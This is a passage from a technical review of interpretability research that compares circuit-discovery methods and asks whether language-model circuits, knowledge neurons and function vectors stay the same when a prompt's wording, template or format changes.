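On DoubleIO, the model still ranks the right name above the wrong one about 89 per cent of the time, so the three-step algorithm cannot fully explain the model's behaviour. The circuit should have failed, but it did better than the model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, in which researchers replace the activity on every path outside the circuit with an average. The second "Tom" is the only word whose path through the duplicate-token heads keeps its original activity. Those heads can therefore detect that Tom is repeated but not that Anna is,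 and so the test itself produces the circuit's right answer. They call this S2 hacking, after the second subject token.

They also searched for new circuits on the two variants. Both new circuits contained every component of the original, and their edges overlapped with the original ones by 92 per cent for DoubleIO and 85 per cent for TripleIO. They added only edges from the extra words. This suggests that the model reuses one mechanism when the wording changes, but a circuit for a whole variant cannot show whether the model treats every sentence of that variant alike.

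### A circuit for every sentence

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced circuits for single sentences. For each task, they used 1,000 sentences built from several templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for names or nouns.

They scored the edges with a new estimator, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which modifies EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the comparison prompt to the eliciting prompt in *K* small steps. Let *a<sup>k</sup>* be an edge's activation at step *k* and *g<sup>k</sup>* the slope of the output measure with respect to it. The two scores are

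$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^K - a^0)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average slope. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by the slope at that step, so a large change contributes nothing if the output is insensitive to the activation at that point.

A simplified example from their proof shows how this can alter the ranking. One edge's activation rises by 1, 3 and 1 in three steps, with slopes of 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect on the output is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. CEAP gives the same score, but EAP-IG gives 5 × ⅔ ≈ 3.3. A second edge rises by 3 in every step with a constant slope of ⅓, so its true effect is 3, and both methods give that score. EAP-IG therefore ranks the less important edge first. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP orders edges correctly whenever the edges' contributions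 to the output add up. In a real network the components also feed into one another, so the guarantee is only approximate.

They tested CEAP on four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and on three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, traced a circuit on each sample separately for every template, and compared the circuits in pairs. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, but they were not consistently more faithful. Some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found with EAP-IG may therefore come from the scoring rule rather than the sample of prompts.

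For the template experiment, Wu and colleagues ranked all edges separately for each sentence by the absolute value of their scores and kept the highest. They chose the circuit size by the average unfaithfulness, which for one sentence is

$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{change in output that the circuit reproduces}}{\text{change in output in the full model}}\,\right| .$$

In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, they generally used enough edges to bring the average *U* below 0.2. They then computed the Jaccard index for every pair of sentences.

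The templates for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. The same groups appeared when the researchers compared the full rankings of edges, so the choice of cut-off did not create them.

The templates suggest a reason for the split, although Wu and colleagues do not test it. Both involve subject-verb agreement, but the noun that determines the next verb is in a different place. In sentences like "The senators like to watch television shows and", it is the first noun, so the model has to carry the information that it is plural across several words. In "The teachers the parents", it is the last word, so the information is already at the position where the model makes its prediction. The comparison prompt also changes a different noun in each case.

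Wu and colleagues also swapped circuits between these two kinds of sentence. The "senators" circuit had 712 edges and the "teachers" circuit had 754, with a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they shared about 164 edges. The researchers measured the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

| Sentence | Full model | Its own circuit | The other sentence's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
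| "Senators" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "Teachers" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

With the "senators" circuit, the model favoured the wrong verb form on the "teachers" sentence, while the "teachers" circuit worked fairly well on the "senators" sentence. The overlap between the circuits is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this difference. The authors chose this single pair as an illustration, so it does not show how often transfer fails.

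The other two tasks give less clear-cut results. In IOI, the single-sentence circuits in GPT-2 small were still above the 0.2 limit at 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's total, so even circuits of that size are incomplete. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates in all three tasks. But the Greater-Than templates differ only in the tens digit of the starting year, and it would be more accurate to say that the circuit shifts gradually as that digit changes.

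### Does sparse training merge the circuits?

One possible remedy is to train models in which most weights are zero. Such models have smaller task circuits, perhaps because they must solve every version of a task with the same few parts. Wu and colleagues tested this on small models trained to write code, comparing existing sparse models with dense ones. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the other is to continue correctly after "else" or "elif". The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits for sentences from different templates, with every circuit limited to about 5.2 per cent of the edges.

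| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Among the sparse models, overlap rose as the number of non-zero weights fell. However, the dense model had a higher overlap than all three sparse ones on quotation marks, and only the sparsest clearly exceeded it on the other task. Greater sparsity also increased the overlap between circuits for the two tasks, so the sparser models may be reusing the same parts for several purposes without having merged the templates into one algorithm. Models that were also trained to keep most activations at zero had even lower overlaps, between 0.21 and 0.35.

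Two random circuits of this size would have an index of about 0.03, so circuits for different code templates share far more edges than expected by chance. The near-zero overlap for GPT-2 on subject-verb agreement is not typical of every model and task.

### Tracing attention without a comparison prompt

Every EAP circuit depends on a comparison prompt, and templates usually differ in which word that prompt changes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence by using ACC++, where ACC stands for attention-causal communication. The method explains why each attention head attends where it does, and it needs only one run of the model on one prompt.

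At each token, which Franco and colleagues call the destination, a head spreads its attention over that token and the earlier ones, the sources. The attention weights add up to 1. Before this normalisation, the score for destination *d* and source *s* is

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s),$$

where *x<sub>d</sub>* and *x<sub>s</sub>* are the residual-stream vectors of the two tokens and Ω is a matrix made from the head's weights. The right-hand side splits Ω into pairs of directions, *u<sub>k</sub>* and *v<sub>k</sub>*, with strengths σ<sub>k</sub>. Each pair works like a channel. If the destination vector contains *u<sub>k</sub>* and the source vector contains *v<sub>k</sub>*, the channel raises the score.

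ACC++ traces a prompt in five steps:

1. It starts with the components that directly affect the logit of the answer and finds the pairs of tokens between which the attention heads among them attend strongly.
2. For one such pair, it splits the destination vector into the contributions of all earlier components, and splits each contribution by channel. Every combination of a component and a channel is a candidate signal.
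3. It estimates how much each candidate adds to the attention weight. A candidate that raises the scores of all source tokens equally gets no credit, because it leaves the weights unchanged.
4. It removes candidates in order of importance until the weight falls below a threshold. In the IOI experiments the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens available, so at the tenth token it is 0.25. The removed candidates become edges of the circuit.
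5. It repeats the search for the source token, then moves back to the heads that wrote the selected signals and continues until there is no attention left to explain.

The average IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 154 edges. The method's two main limits are that it does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal and that it selects signals for their effect on attention weights rather than on the final answer. However, Franco and colleagues found that removing selected signals often changes IOI performance, while removing random signals has a much weaker effect.

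### Grouping prompts into families

Franco and colleagues built 3,000 IOI prompts from 15 wordings, each in two name orders. In the ABBA order, the indirect object comes first ("Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave…"), and in the BABA order, the subject comes first ("Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave…"). They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly and described each circuit as a set of edges labelled with their channels. They then measured the Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between circuits and repeatedly merged the two closest groups.

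The results differed across the three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear subgroups for wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small groups that followed the wording, and name order mattered little. In Gemma-2-2B, they tended somewhat to separate by name order, but the boundaries were blurred and several groups mixed both orders and wordings. A prompt set that varies the wording but keeps one name order would make the GPT-2 small circuit look stable and miss the change that affects it most.

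To compare families, the researchers represent each family by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the family's other circuits. Unlike an average of the circuits, this is always one that the method traced on a real prompt.

In GPT-2, the representative circuits of the two families share a name-mover head, head 9 in layer 9, but it receives very different signals in each. In BABA, the indirect object is the second of the two names, and four heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as the second item in a parallel pair. In ABBA, the indirect object comes first, so this signal would select the wrong name, and the name-mover head receives more general signals about sentence structure. These descriptions are suggestive at best, as the authors acknowledge. In automatic tests judged by another language model, 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 but only 31 per cent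 in Gemma had a description that fitted them better than chance.

In Pythia, two families of prompts can differ for a more trivial reason. One wording has the characters "working at" a place and another has them "commuting to" it. The extra "to" leads the model to use one head a second time, apparently to tell the two occurrences of "to" apart. Franco and colleagues find the two circuits otherwise highly similar. A difference in family is therefore weak evidence that a model solves the task differently.

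Different edges can also carry much the same information. In the GPT-2 representatives, one head in the BABA circuit receives nearly the same signal as a different head in the ABBA circuit. A Jaccard index counts this as a complete mismatch.

The unit of comparison affects how distinct the families look. Templates separate least clearly when the researchers compare only heads and MLPs, more clearly when they compare edges, and most clearly when they add the channels. Two studies could therefore agree on the components but disagree on whether the model has one circuit or several.

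Translation gave a similar pattern. Franco and colleagues traced 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so reversing two names changed the circuit more than translating the sentence. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits grouped by language and not by name order. Both models used mostly the same heads and MLPs in all four languages, but many of the signals were specific to one language. Circuits differed more between less closely related languages, but that comparison used only six language pairs.

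### When another prompt's circuit works better

A circuit traced on one prompt is noisy, and its errors are hard to detect. Wu and colleagues found unfaithfulness scores of around 20 for some sentences, where 0 is perfect. Most scores this extreme arise because the full model's output barely changes between the two prompts being compared, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. They are therefore poor evidence that the circuit lacks important edges.

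Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, met the same problem with multiple-choice questions. On one question, the model scored −0.04, and it scored −0.16 on a version without the key information. A circuit scored 0.10, which means it recovered 215 per cent of the model's performance under the usual formula. Wu and Barez replace the formula with a measure between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the circuit matches the model exactly and 0 if the circuit's score differs from the model's by at least the gap between the model's scores on the two versions of the question.

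They then compared circuits from different prompts. For one IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG failed to find a circuit that reproduced the model's answer. When they ran the same search on other prompts and applied the resulting circuits to the original prompt, some small circuits did reproduce the answer. They call the other prompts paraphrases, although in this task those prompts were drawn at random from the dataset.

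Wu and Barez attribute this to noisy gradients and to the method scoring each edge separately, which ignores how edges work together. Small errors in the scores change which edges are included, so whether a circuit works is partly luck. Wu and Barez therefore built a search procedure that traces circuits from a prompt and its paraphrases and keeps whichever best reproduces the model's answer to the original. On exam-style questions from the MMLU benchmark, circuits found this way reached an average score of about 0.6 with 1.3 per cent of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Circuits traced from the original question alone needed 51.7 per cent of the edges to do as well.

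The best of ten attempts cannot be worse than the first, so part of this improvement is guaranteed. The winning circuit might also reproduce the answer by accident. Two of Wu and Barez's results suggest that selection and chance do not explain all of the improvement. For one IOI prompt, they compared circuits of 500 edges from the prompt itself and its paraphrases with a circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts. All of them shared 66 edges, and another 23 appeared in every circuit except the prompt's own. In a separate test on 32 prompts about gender stereotypes, removing gender-related features found through each prompt's best circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for features found through its worst circuit.

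Small overlap between two single-prompt circuits does not by itself show that the model used two mechanisms. The scoring method may have missed some edges in one circuit, and a circuit traced on one prompt may still reproduce the behaviour on the other even if the two circuits share few edges.

Noise does not explain the template groups, however. It would reduce the overlap between sentences from the same template as much as between sentences from different templates, but circuits within each group overlap substantially. Researchers cannot split a single prompt in half, so this within-template overlap serves in place of a split-half ceiling. The contrast on subject-verb agreement shows that the edge scores differ systematically between templates. Finding out how often that difference affects behaviour would require a transfer test across many pairs of sentences.

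### A task circuit or a family of prompts

Wu and colleagues conclude that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because models use different circuits for different templates and people can express a task in countless templates. Steering a model through a circuit found on known templates could then produce unexpected results on new ones.

This argument also requires that new templates keep leading to new circuits. If most later templates used circuits already found, a handful of circuits could cover the task, however many templates there were. Franco and colleagues found only two main families in GPT-2 across 15 wordings and two name orders, and the agreement sentences of Wu and colleagues also fell into two groups. The results for Pythia, which had many small groups, and Gemma, which had no clean ones, give more support to the pessimistic view. The 15 IOI wordings are also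 very similar to one another, and ordinary text would vary much more.

Franco and colleagues respond to the same kind of evidence by tracing each prompt, sorting the traces into families and describing one representative per family, without assuming that the task has a single circuit. Wu and colleagues object that there is no principled way to tell which templates will share a circuit, so researchers can identify the families only after tracing the prompts. This objection matters most to researchers who want to predict what an intervention will do on new prompts, since a family is still a useful description of the prompts already traced.

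The two positions overlap, because Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, which is much the same as a family. The remaining disagreement is about whether the dependence on templates is a flaw in the models. Wu and colleagues think it is, because a person could solve all the prompts with one algorithm, and a model that needs several has failed to compress the task. They would like models to be trained to use a single circuit, though their own results on sparse training give little reason to expect that this would work.

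### Why pooled circuits overlap more

Overlap is near zero between templates but much higher for pooled circuits, where Méloux and colleagues found an average index of 0.80 after paraphrasing and Feldhus and colleagues found an overlap of 62 per cent after rewording an instruction. These results can both be true because the studies differ in how they combine scores, how much they change the wording and how many edges they keep.

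Averaging can hide a dependence on wording completely. Suppose a model refuses orders and questions through partly different edges, with the following scores.

| Edge | Orders | Questions | Average of an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If each circuit has two edges, an order gives edges 1 and 3, a question gives edges 2 and 3, and the index between them is 1/3. The pooled circuit consists of edges 1 and 2. If a researcher rewords the whole set but keeps the mixture even, the pooled circuit stays the same and the index is 1. Yet this circuit doesn't match the circuit for any single prompt, and it leaves out edge 3, the only edge that both kinds of request use. Wu and colleagues point out that prompt sets in circuit studies, including the one by Méloux and colleagues, usually mix several templates. Averaging also reduces noise, which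 raises the overlap even if all the prompts use the same mechanism. Using 1,000 edges on IOI, Wu and Barez recovered about 65 per cent of GPT-2 small's performance with a pooled circuit and less than 50 per cent with single-prompt circuits.

The studies also change the wording in different ways. Turning a question about a sentence into a command to rate it leaves the sentence unchanged. The agreement templates move the noun that determines the verb, and reversing the names in IOI moves the answer. We would expect the circuit to change more when the relevant information moves. The results of Feldhus and colleagues also suggest this, since the overlap fell further when they renamed the labels that mark each part of the prompt. Pythia's separate groups for "working at" and "commuting to" show that a small change can matter too, at least when the comparison includes channels as well as edges.

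Circuit size can greatly affect measured overlap. Some of the IOI circuits in the paraphrase experiment of Méloux and colleagues have only seven edges, while Wu and colleagues used a target of 826 edges when they swapped circuits between sentences. Two circuits of 826 edges could share their seven strongest edges and nothing else. Their Jaccard index would be 7/1,645, or about 0.004, but if the researchers had kept only the top seven edges, it would be 1. The index gives every edge in a circuit the same weight, regardless of its importance. In the grading circuits of Feldhus and colleagues, however, larger circuits overlapped more.

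The most extreme figures come from different tasks, since the near-zero overlap is for subject-verb agreement, which Méloux and colleagues left out of their paraphrase test. None of these studies measures the overlap between wordings with both pooled and single-prompt circuits of the same size for the same sentences, so it remains unclear how much of the gap comes from averaging rather than from the other differences.

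## Components found under one phrasing and tested under another

In a transfer test, researchers find components with one kind of prompt, remove or alter them while the model runs on another kind, and record how much the behaviour changes, which overlap does not measure. Wu and colleagues ran a small test of this sort when they swapped circuits between two agreement sentences, and the transfer worked in only one direction.

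### Reading a two-by-two table

Suppose researchers find 20 attention heads using harmful requests phrased as orders, and 20 using the same requests phrased as questions. They switch off each set in turn and measure the fall in the refusal rate in percentage points. The results might look like this.

| Heads found with | Tested on orders | Tested on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 50 | 18 |
| Questions | 20 | 20 |

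The two transfers, 18 and 20, look about equal. But 18 is nearly as much as the question heads themselves achieve on questions, while 20 is less than half of what the order heads achieve on orders. A fairer measure divides each transfer by the effect of the components found with the phrasing under test:

$$T(A \to B) = \frac{E(A,B)}{E(B,B)},$$

where *E(A,B)* is the effect on phrasing *B* of components found with phrasing *A*. Here *T* is 18/20 = 0.9 from orders to questions and 20/50 = 0.4 from questions to orders.

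This transfer is asymmetric, perhaps because questions depend on only some of the heads that orders do. Alternatively, the search with questions may have found weaker heads, which would explain why those heads have a small effect on both kinds of prompt.

If both ratios were close to 1, the transfer would be symmetric and either set would work for either phrasing. The two sets could still contain different components, because when one head passes information to another, switching off either one disrupts the same pathway.

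If both ratios were no higher than for randomly chosen heads, the transfer would have failed. That would suggest that the two phrasings depend on different heads, but only if each set of heads has a large effect under its own phrasing. The same table can be used for any two kinds of prompt, including two types of refusal.

### Knowledge neurons

Factual recall suits this test because a fact has one right answer and many possible phrasings. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. The study used 27,738 facts with about nine phrasings each, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

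For each phrasing of a fact, they used integrated gradients, with a baseline activation of zero, to score each neuron's effect on the probability of the right answer. They selected neurons with at least a fifth of the highest score. Of these, they kept only the neurons that appeared for most phrasings of the fact, adjusting the exact cut-off until facts had two to five neurons on average.

This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation changed the probability by less than 2 per cent.

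Dai and colleagues assumed that all phrasings of a fact share the neurons that express it, and that neurons specific to one phrasing represent grammar or vocabulary. Because their method discards phrasing-specific neurons, it cannot detect when a model stores a fact differently for different phrasings.

### Facts whose neurons change with the question

In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and compared the neurons found with each phrasing, using 27,610 facts, GPT-2 and two Llama models. Their consistency score for a fact is the number of neurons found with more than one phrasing divided by the number found with at least one. If 30 different neurons are found across all phrasings and 3 of them are found with more than one, the score is 0.1, which the study used as the boundary between consistent and inconsistent facts.

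| | GPT-2 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent facts, by the 2021 method | 44% | 60% | 84% |
| Inconsistent by all three attribution methods tried | 42% | 55% | 77% |
| Average score of consistent facts (2021 method) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Average score of inconsistent facts (2021 method) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The shares of facts classed as consistent and inconsistent depend on where the boundary between them is set. When an algorithm set it from the data, the 2021 method classed 59, 79 and 77 per cent of facts as inconsistent. Even for facts classed as consistent, only about a fifth of the neurons appear for more than one phrasing, so the label overstates the agreement. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because each set of neurons comes from a single prompt.

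Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how the answer's probability changed when they suppressed or enhanced a query's own neurons, several groups of neurons found with other phrasings of the same fact, and randomly chosen neurons. The query's own neurons had a strong effect for both consistent and inconsistent facts. Neurons found with other phrasings had a much weaker effect than the query's own for inconsistent facts, and the difference was smaller for consistent facts.

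These groups differ in size, which makes their effects harder to compare. For inconsistent facts, the neurons common to all the other phrasings had the weakest effect. An inconsistent fact has few such neurons by definition, so we would expect them to have little effect. The random group was the same size as the group of the query's own neurons, but not the other groups.

In a cleaner test, Chen and colleagues set the weights of the neurons found for one query to zero, then counted how often the model failed to give the right answer to that query and to other phrasings of it.

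| Model | Consistent facts: same query | Consistent facts: other phrasings | Inconsistent facts: same query | Inconsistent facts: other phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 55% | 47% | 50% | 9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 33% | 34% | 36% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B | 28% | 30% | 34% | 4% |

For consistent facts, the edit worked almost as well on other phrasings as on the original query, or slightly better. For inconsistent facts, it was only 12 to 31 per cent as effective on other phrasings as on the original query. The edit had a similar effect on the original query for both kinds of fact, so the difference cannot be explained by the edit being weaker overall for inconsistent facts. These figures are averages over phrasings, so they would hide any asymmetry between two particular phrasings.

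The researchers also tried to replace the answer instead of erasing it. For inconsistent facts, the model gave the new answer for 29–44 per cent of the original queries but only 7–11 per cent of other phrasings. This test is useful because general damage can make a model lose an answer but is unlikely to make it produce a particular new one.

Erasing the neurons of all phrasings together did affect other phrasings, with failure rates of 40 to 60 per cent for inconsistent facts. But it also more than doubled the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict ordinary text. In Llama-3-8B, the share of unrelated questions that the edit left unaffected fell from 90 to 50 per cent, so some of the apparent transfer between phrasings is probably general damage to the model.

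Chen and colleagues conclude that, for inconsistent facts, the neurons depend on the query rather than the fact. Results from their improved editing method suggest that this is too strong. The method ranks neurons by their average score across phrasings minus a penalty for variation, so it favours neurons that matter moderately under every phrasing. Erasing those neurons caused failures on 30 to 40 per cent of other phrasings of inconsistent facts and raised perplexity by only 6 to 10 per cent. Even these facts therefore seem to have some shared neurons, though these neurons may not rank high enough to be selected for any single phrasing. The method chose its neurons using the phrasings of the same fact, so a test on new phrasings would be more convincing.

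### Later work on factual recall

Consistency across prompts can also mislead. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeats the 2021 attribution method on 20 prompts about different facts and finds eight neurons that each appear for at least 16 of them. Setting the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, though we would expect it to fall if those neurons stored the fact. The paper argues that these neurons route information, and that the attribution method picks out neurons that influence the answer, whether or not they store the fact.

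This replication is very small and omits the filter that keeps neurons shared across phrasings, although that filter would probably not remove neurons that respond to almost any prompt. The editing results of Chen and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because erasing the neurons for consistent facts left 79 to 93 per cent of unrelated answers intact, only slightly fewer than for inconsistent facts. Most of the effect is therefore specific to the fact or to closely related ones.

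*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses neurons found with single-fact questions to control the answers to questions that need two linked facts. For example, it finds neurons by asking separately which company makes a car and who chairs that company, then tests those neurons by asking who chairs the maker of the car. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that became wrong after the neurons were suppressed.

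| Neurons suppressed | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those for both facts | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Random neurons, same number | 9% | 26% | 4% |

The transfer is strong in all three models, and enhancing the neurons also corrected 31 to 38 per cent of the wrong answers. But the study covers only one of the four ways to pair the phrasing used to find neurons with the phrasing used to test them. Without neurons found directly on the two-fact questions, we cannot tell whether 77 per cent is close to the maximum. Neurons for unrelated facts would also be a stricter comparison than random ones.

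Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, varied the format of the question as well as its wording. The formats included open questions, blanks to fill in, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. For every combination of a fact and a format, they trained a mask, which is a list of neurons and heads to switch off. Training rewarded masks that met three conditions:

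- switching the components off reduces the answer to chance level;
- copying their activations into a prompt with the subject blanked out restores the answer;
- neither change affects other facts, or the same fact in other formats.

Each mask was trained on five phrasings and tested on two new ones. For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the components a mask selected lowered accuracy by 29 to 89 per cent on new phrasings in the same format, but by at most 8 per cent in other formats.

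The failure to transfer between formats is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training penalised any effect on other formats. A model with hundreds of thousands of neurons may contain a small format-specific set of neurons for a fact even if it handles most of the recall with components shared across formats. The experiment shows that such sets exist but not how much of the recall depends on them. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count how many sets of components encode a fact.

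They also found evidence that does not depend on the masks. Using checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-3-7B, they took facts the model could already use in one format and tested whether it could use them in a second format as soon as it became competent in that format. In 48 per cent of 1,031 cases it could not. This is hard to explain if the model reads from one common store in every format, though it might hold a fact in one place and learn to retrieve it separately for each format.

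The separation between formats largely disappeared when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B on facts about landmarks. For each fact, they switched off the components found under whichever other format reduced accuracy most. Accuracy fell by at most 8 per cent when the model answered directly, but by 11 to 31 per cent when it reasoned first. Components found under one format may therefore matter under another when the model reasons first, even if they have little effect on its direct answers.

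Some of the components a model uses to recall a fact may be less sensitive to phrasing than others. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for neurons tied to an entity, such as a person, and tests them across aliases, acronyms, misspellings and languages. It reports early-layer neurons that act as access points for some entities but not all. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), by contrast, traces the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the sentence. This variation is a problem for editing methods that change a single layer, though the paper notes that the results tend to fall in a similar region of the model.

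### Heads found with examples and with instructions

People can ask a model for the capital of Egypt with examples ("Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:") or with an instruction ("Map a country to its capital city"). In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two kinds of prompt engage the same attention heads, using about 50 simple tasks, including antonyms, translation and picking the fruit from a list.

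Their method relies on function vectors. A function vector for task *t* is the sum

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in H} \bar{a}_h^{\,t},$$

where *H* is a small set of attention heads and the bar marks a head's average output at the last token of prompts for that task. Adding *v<sub>t</sub>* to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples or instructions.

To choose the heads for examples, the researchers shuffled the answers in the prompt so that the examples no longer revealed the task. They then patched in one head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. To choose the heads for instructions, they replaced the instruction with random tokens, a Wikipedia passage or an instruction for another task, then patched and scored each head in the same way. In each case they averaged the scores over tasks and kept the top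 20 heads.

The two lists shared 7 heads in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Fewer than one shared head would be expected by chance. Davidson and colleagues then scored each list in both settings, giving a two-by-two table for every model. The figures are the average gain per head in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Example heads on examples | Instruction heads on examples | Example heads on instructions | Instruction heads on instructions |
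|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

In every model, instruction heads help more with examples than example heads help with instructions. In Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, the gains are 0.29 and 0.18, respectively. Davidson and colleagues conclude that following instructions uses heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

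Instruction heads transfer better than example heads in the raw comparison because a successful patch raises the probability much more in the example setting. Dividing each transfer effect by the effect of the heads found in the setting under test reverses the asymmetry. Instruction heads then achieve only 16 to 25 per cent of the effect of example heads on examples, while example heads achieve 28 to 50 per cent of the effect of instruction heads on instructions.

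Davidson and colleagues' reply to this problem is that the median head has a larger effect in the instruction setting. But the median effect is about a thousandth of a percentage point or less, so it describes heads that do almost nothing. Among the top 20 heads, example heads are 2 to 5 times as strong in their own setting as instruction heads are in theirs. The table supports partial transfer in both directions but does not show which direction is stronger.

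In a second experiment, the researchers built mixed function vectors from heads chosen with one kind of prompt and activations recorded on the other. All the mixed vectors gave lower accuracy than the ordinary ones. Vectors that combined instruction heads with activations from examples usually lost less accuracy than the reverse combination, except when the researchers tested base models on shuffled examples. This result fits the original claim better, but the advantage could come from the activations as well as from the heads.

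Two control sets of 20 heads show that the choice of heads matters. Vectors built from the heads with the smallest effects left accuracy the same as with no intervention, and vectors built from the heads with the most negative effects often lowered it. However, the controls do not hold the vector's length constant, and heads with small effects may also produce small outputs.

### When a failed transfer may come from the intervention

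A transfer can fail because the intervention was too weak, was applied at the wrong layer or put the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. An intervention that is too strong can make a transfer falsely appear to succeed, as when Chen and colleagues erased the neurons of every phrasing and damaged the model.

Davidson and colleagues found signs that their results depended on both the strength of the added vector and the layer where they added it. Adding the example vector and the instruction vector together usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from the greater strength. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction vector did poorly when they added it after layer 11 and worked best at layer 15. Choosing the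 best layer for each model left the overall pattern unchanged and made the asymmetry between the mixed vectors clearer.

Varying the vector's strength is the most direct check. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) varied both the strength and the number of attention heads, and reported the best setting for each model. They recorded function vectors for seven concepts, such as antonyms, from open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language and multiple-choice examples. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, pointing in almost unrelated directions. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that vectors from multiple-choice prompts cluster together whatever the concept.

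They then added these vectors to prompts that mixed antonym examples with English–French translations. One prompt ended with "salty", and the antonym vector should have produced "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most in Llama-3.1-70B, in percentage points. It also includes concept vectors, which Opiełka and colleagues built from heads that respond similarly to a concept in every format.

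| Examples used to record the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | Beginnings of French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts failed to produce the antonym. It still had a large effect, moving the output by 53 points towards the bracket that precedes an answer option, so strengthening it would probably have produced more brackets. The French result is less clear, because the translation examples in the prompt already encouraged French. These results come from a single prompt, but across concepts and models, function vectors often lost their effect when the format changed, especially for multiple choice.

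The concept vectors are a positive control. Activity recorded on multiple-choice prompts can produce the right antonym in this prompt, so a mismatch between the formats does not by itself prevent steering. The concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors when the format stayed the same, and very few of their heads were among those with the largest causal effects.

Opiełka and colleagues also patched activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts and again found the same heads for function vectors. In their experiments, changing the format changed what the heads wrote to the residual stream much more than it changed which heads mattered. Davidson and colleagues found that replacing examples with instructions changed most of the top heads. The two results are compatible because Opiełka and colleagues presented the task through examples in every format they used.

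It is harder to rule out that zeroing neurons spoils answers by putting the model into an unfamiliar internal state. The model may tolerate this less well under one phrasing than another, and suppressing random neurons gives a rough measure of that fragility. In the study of two-fact questions, suppressing random neurons spoiled 26 per cent of correct answers in Llama-2-7B and 4 per cent in Llama-3-8B, so the same transfer figure would mean less in Llama-2-7B.

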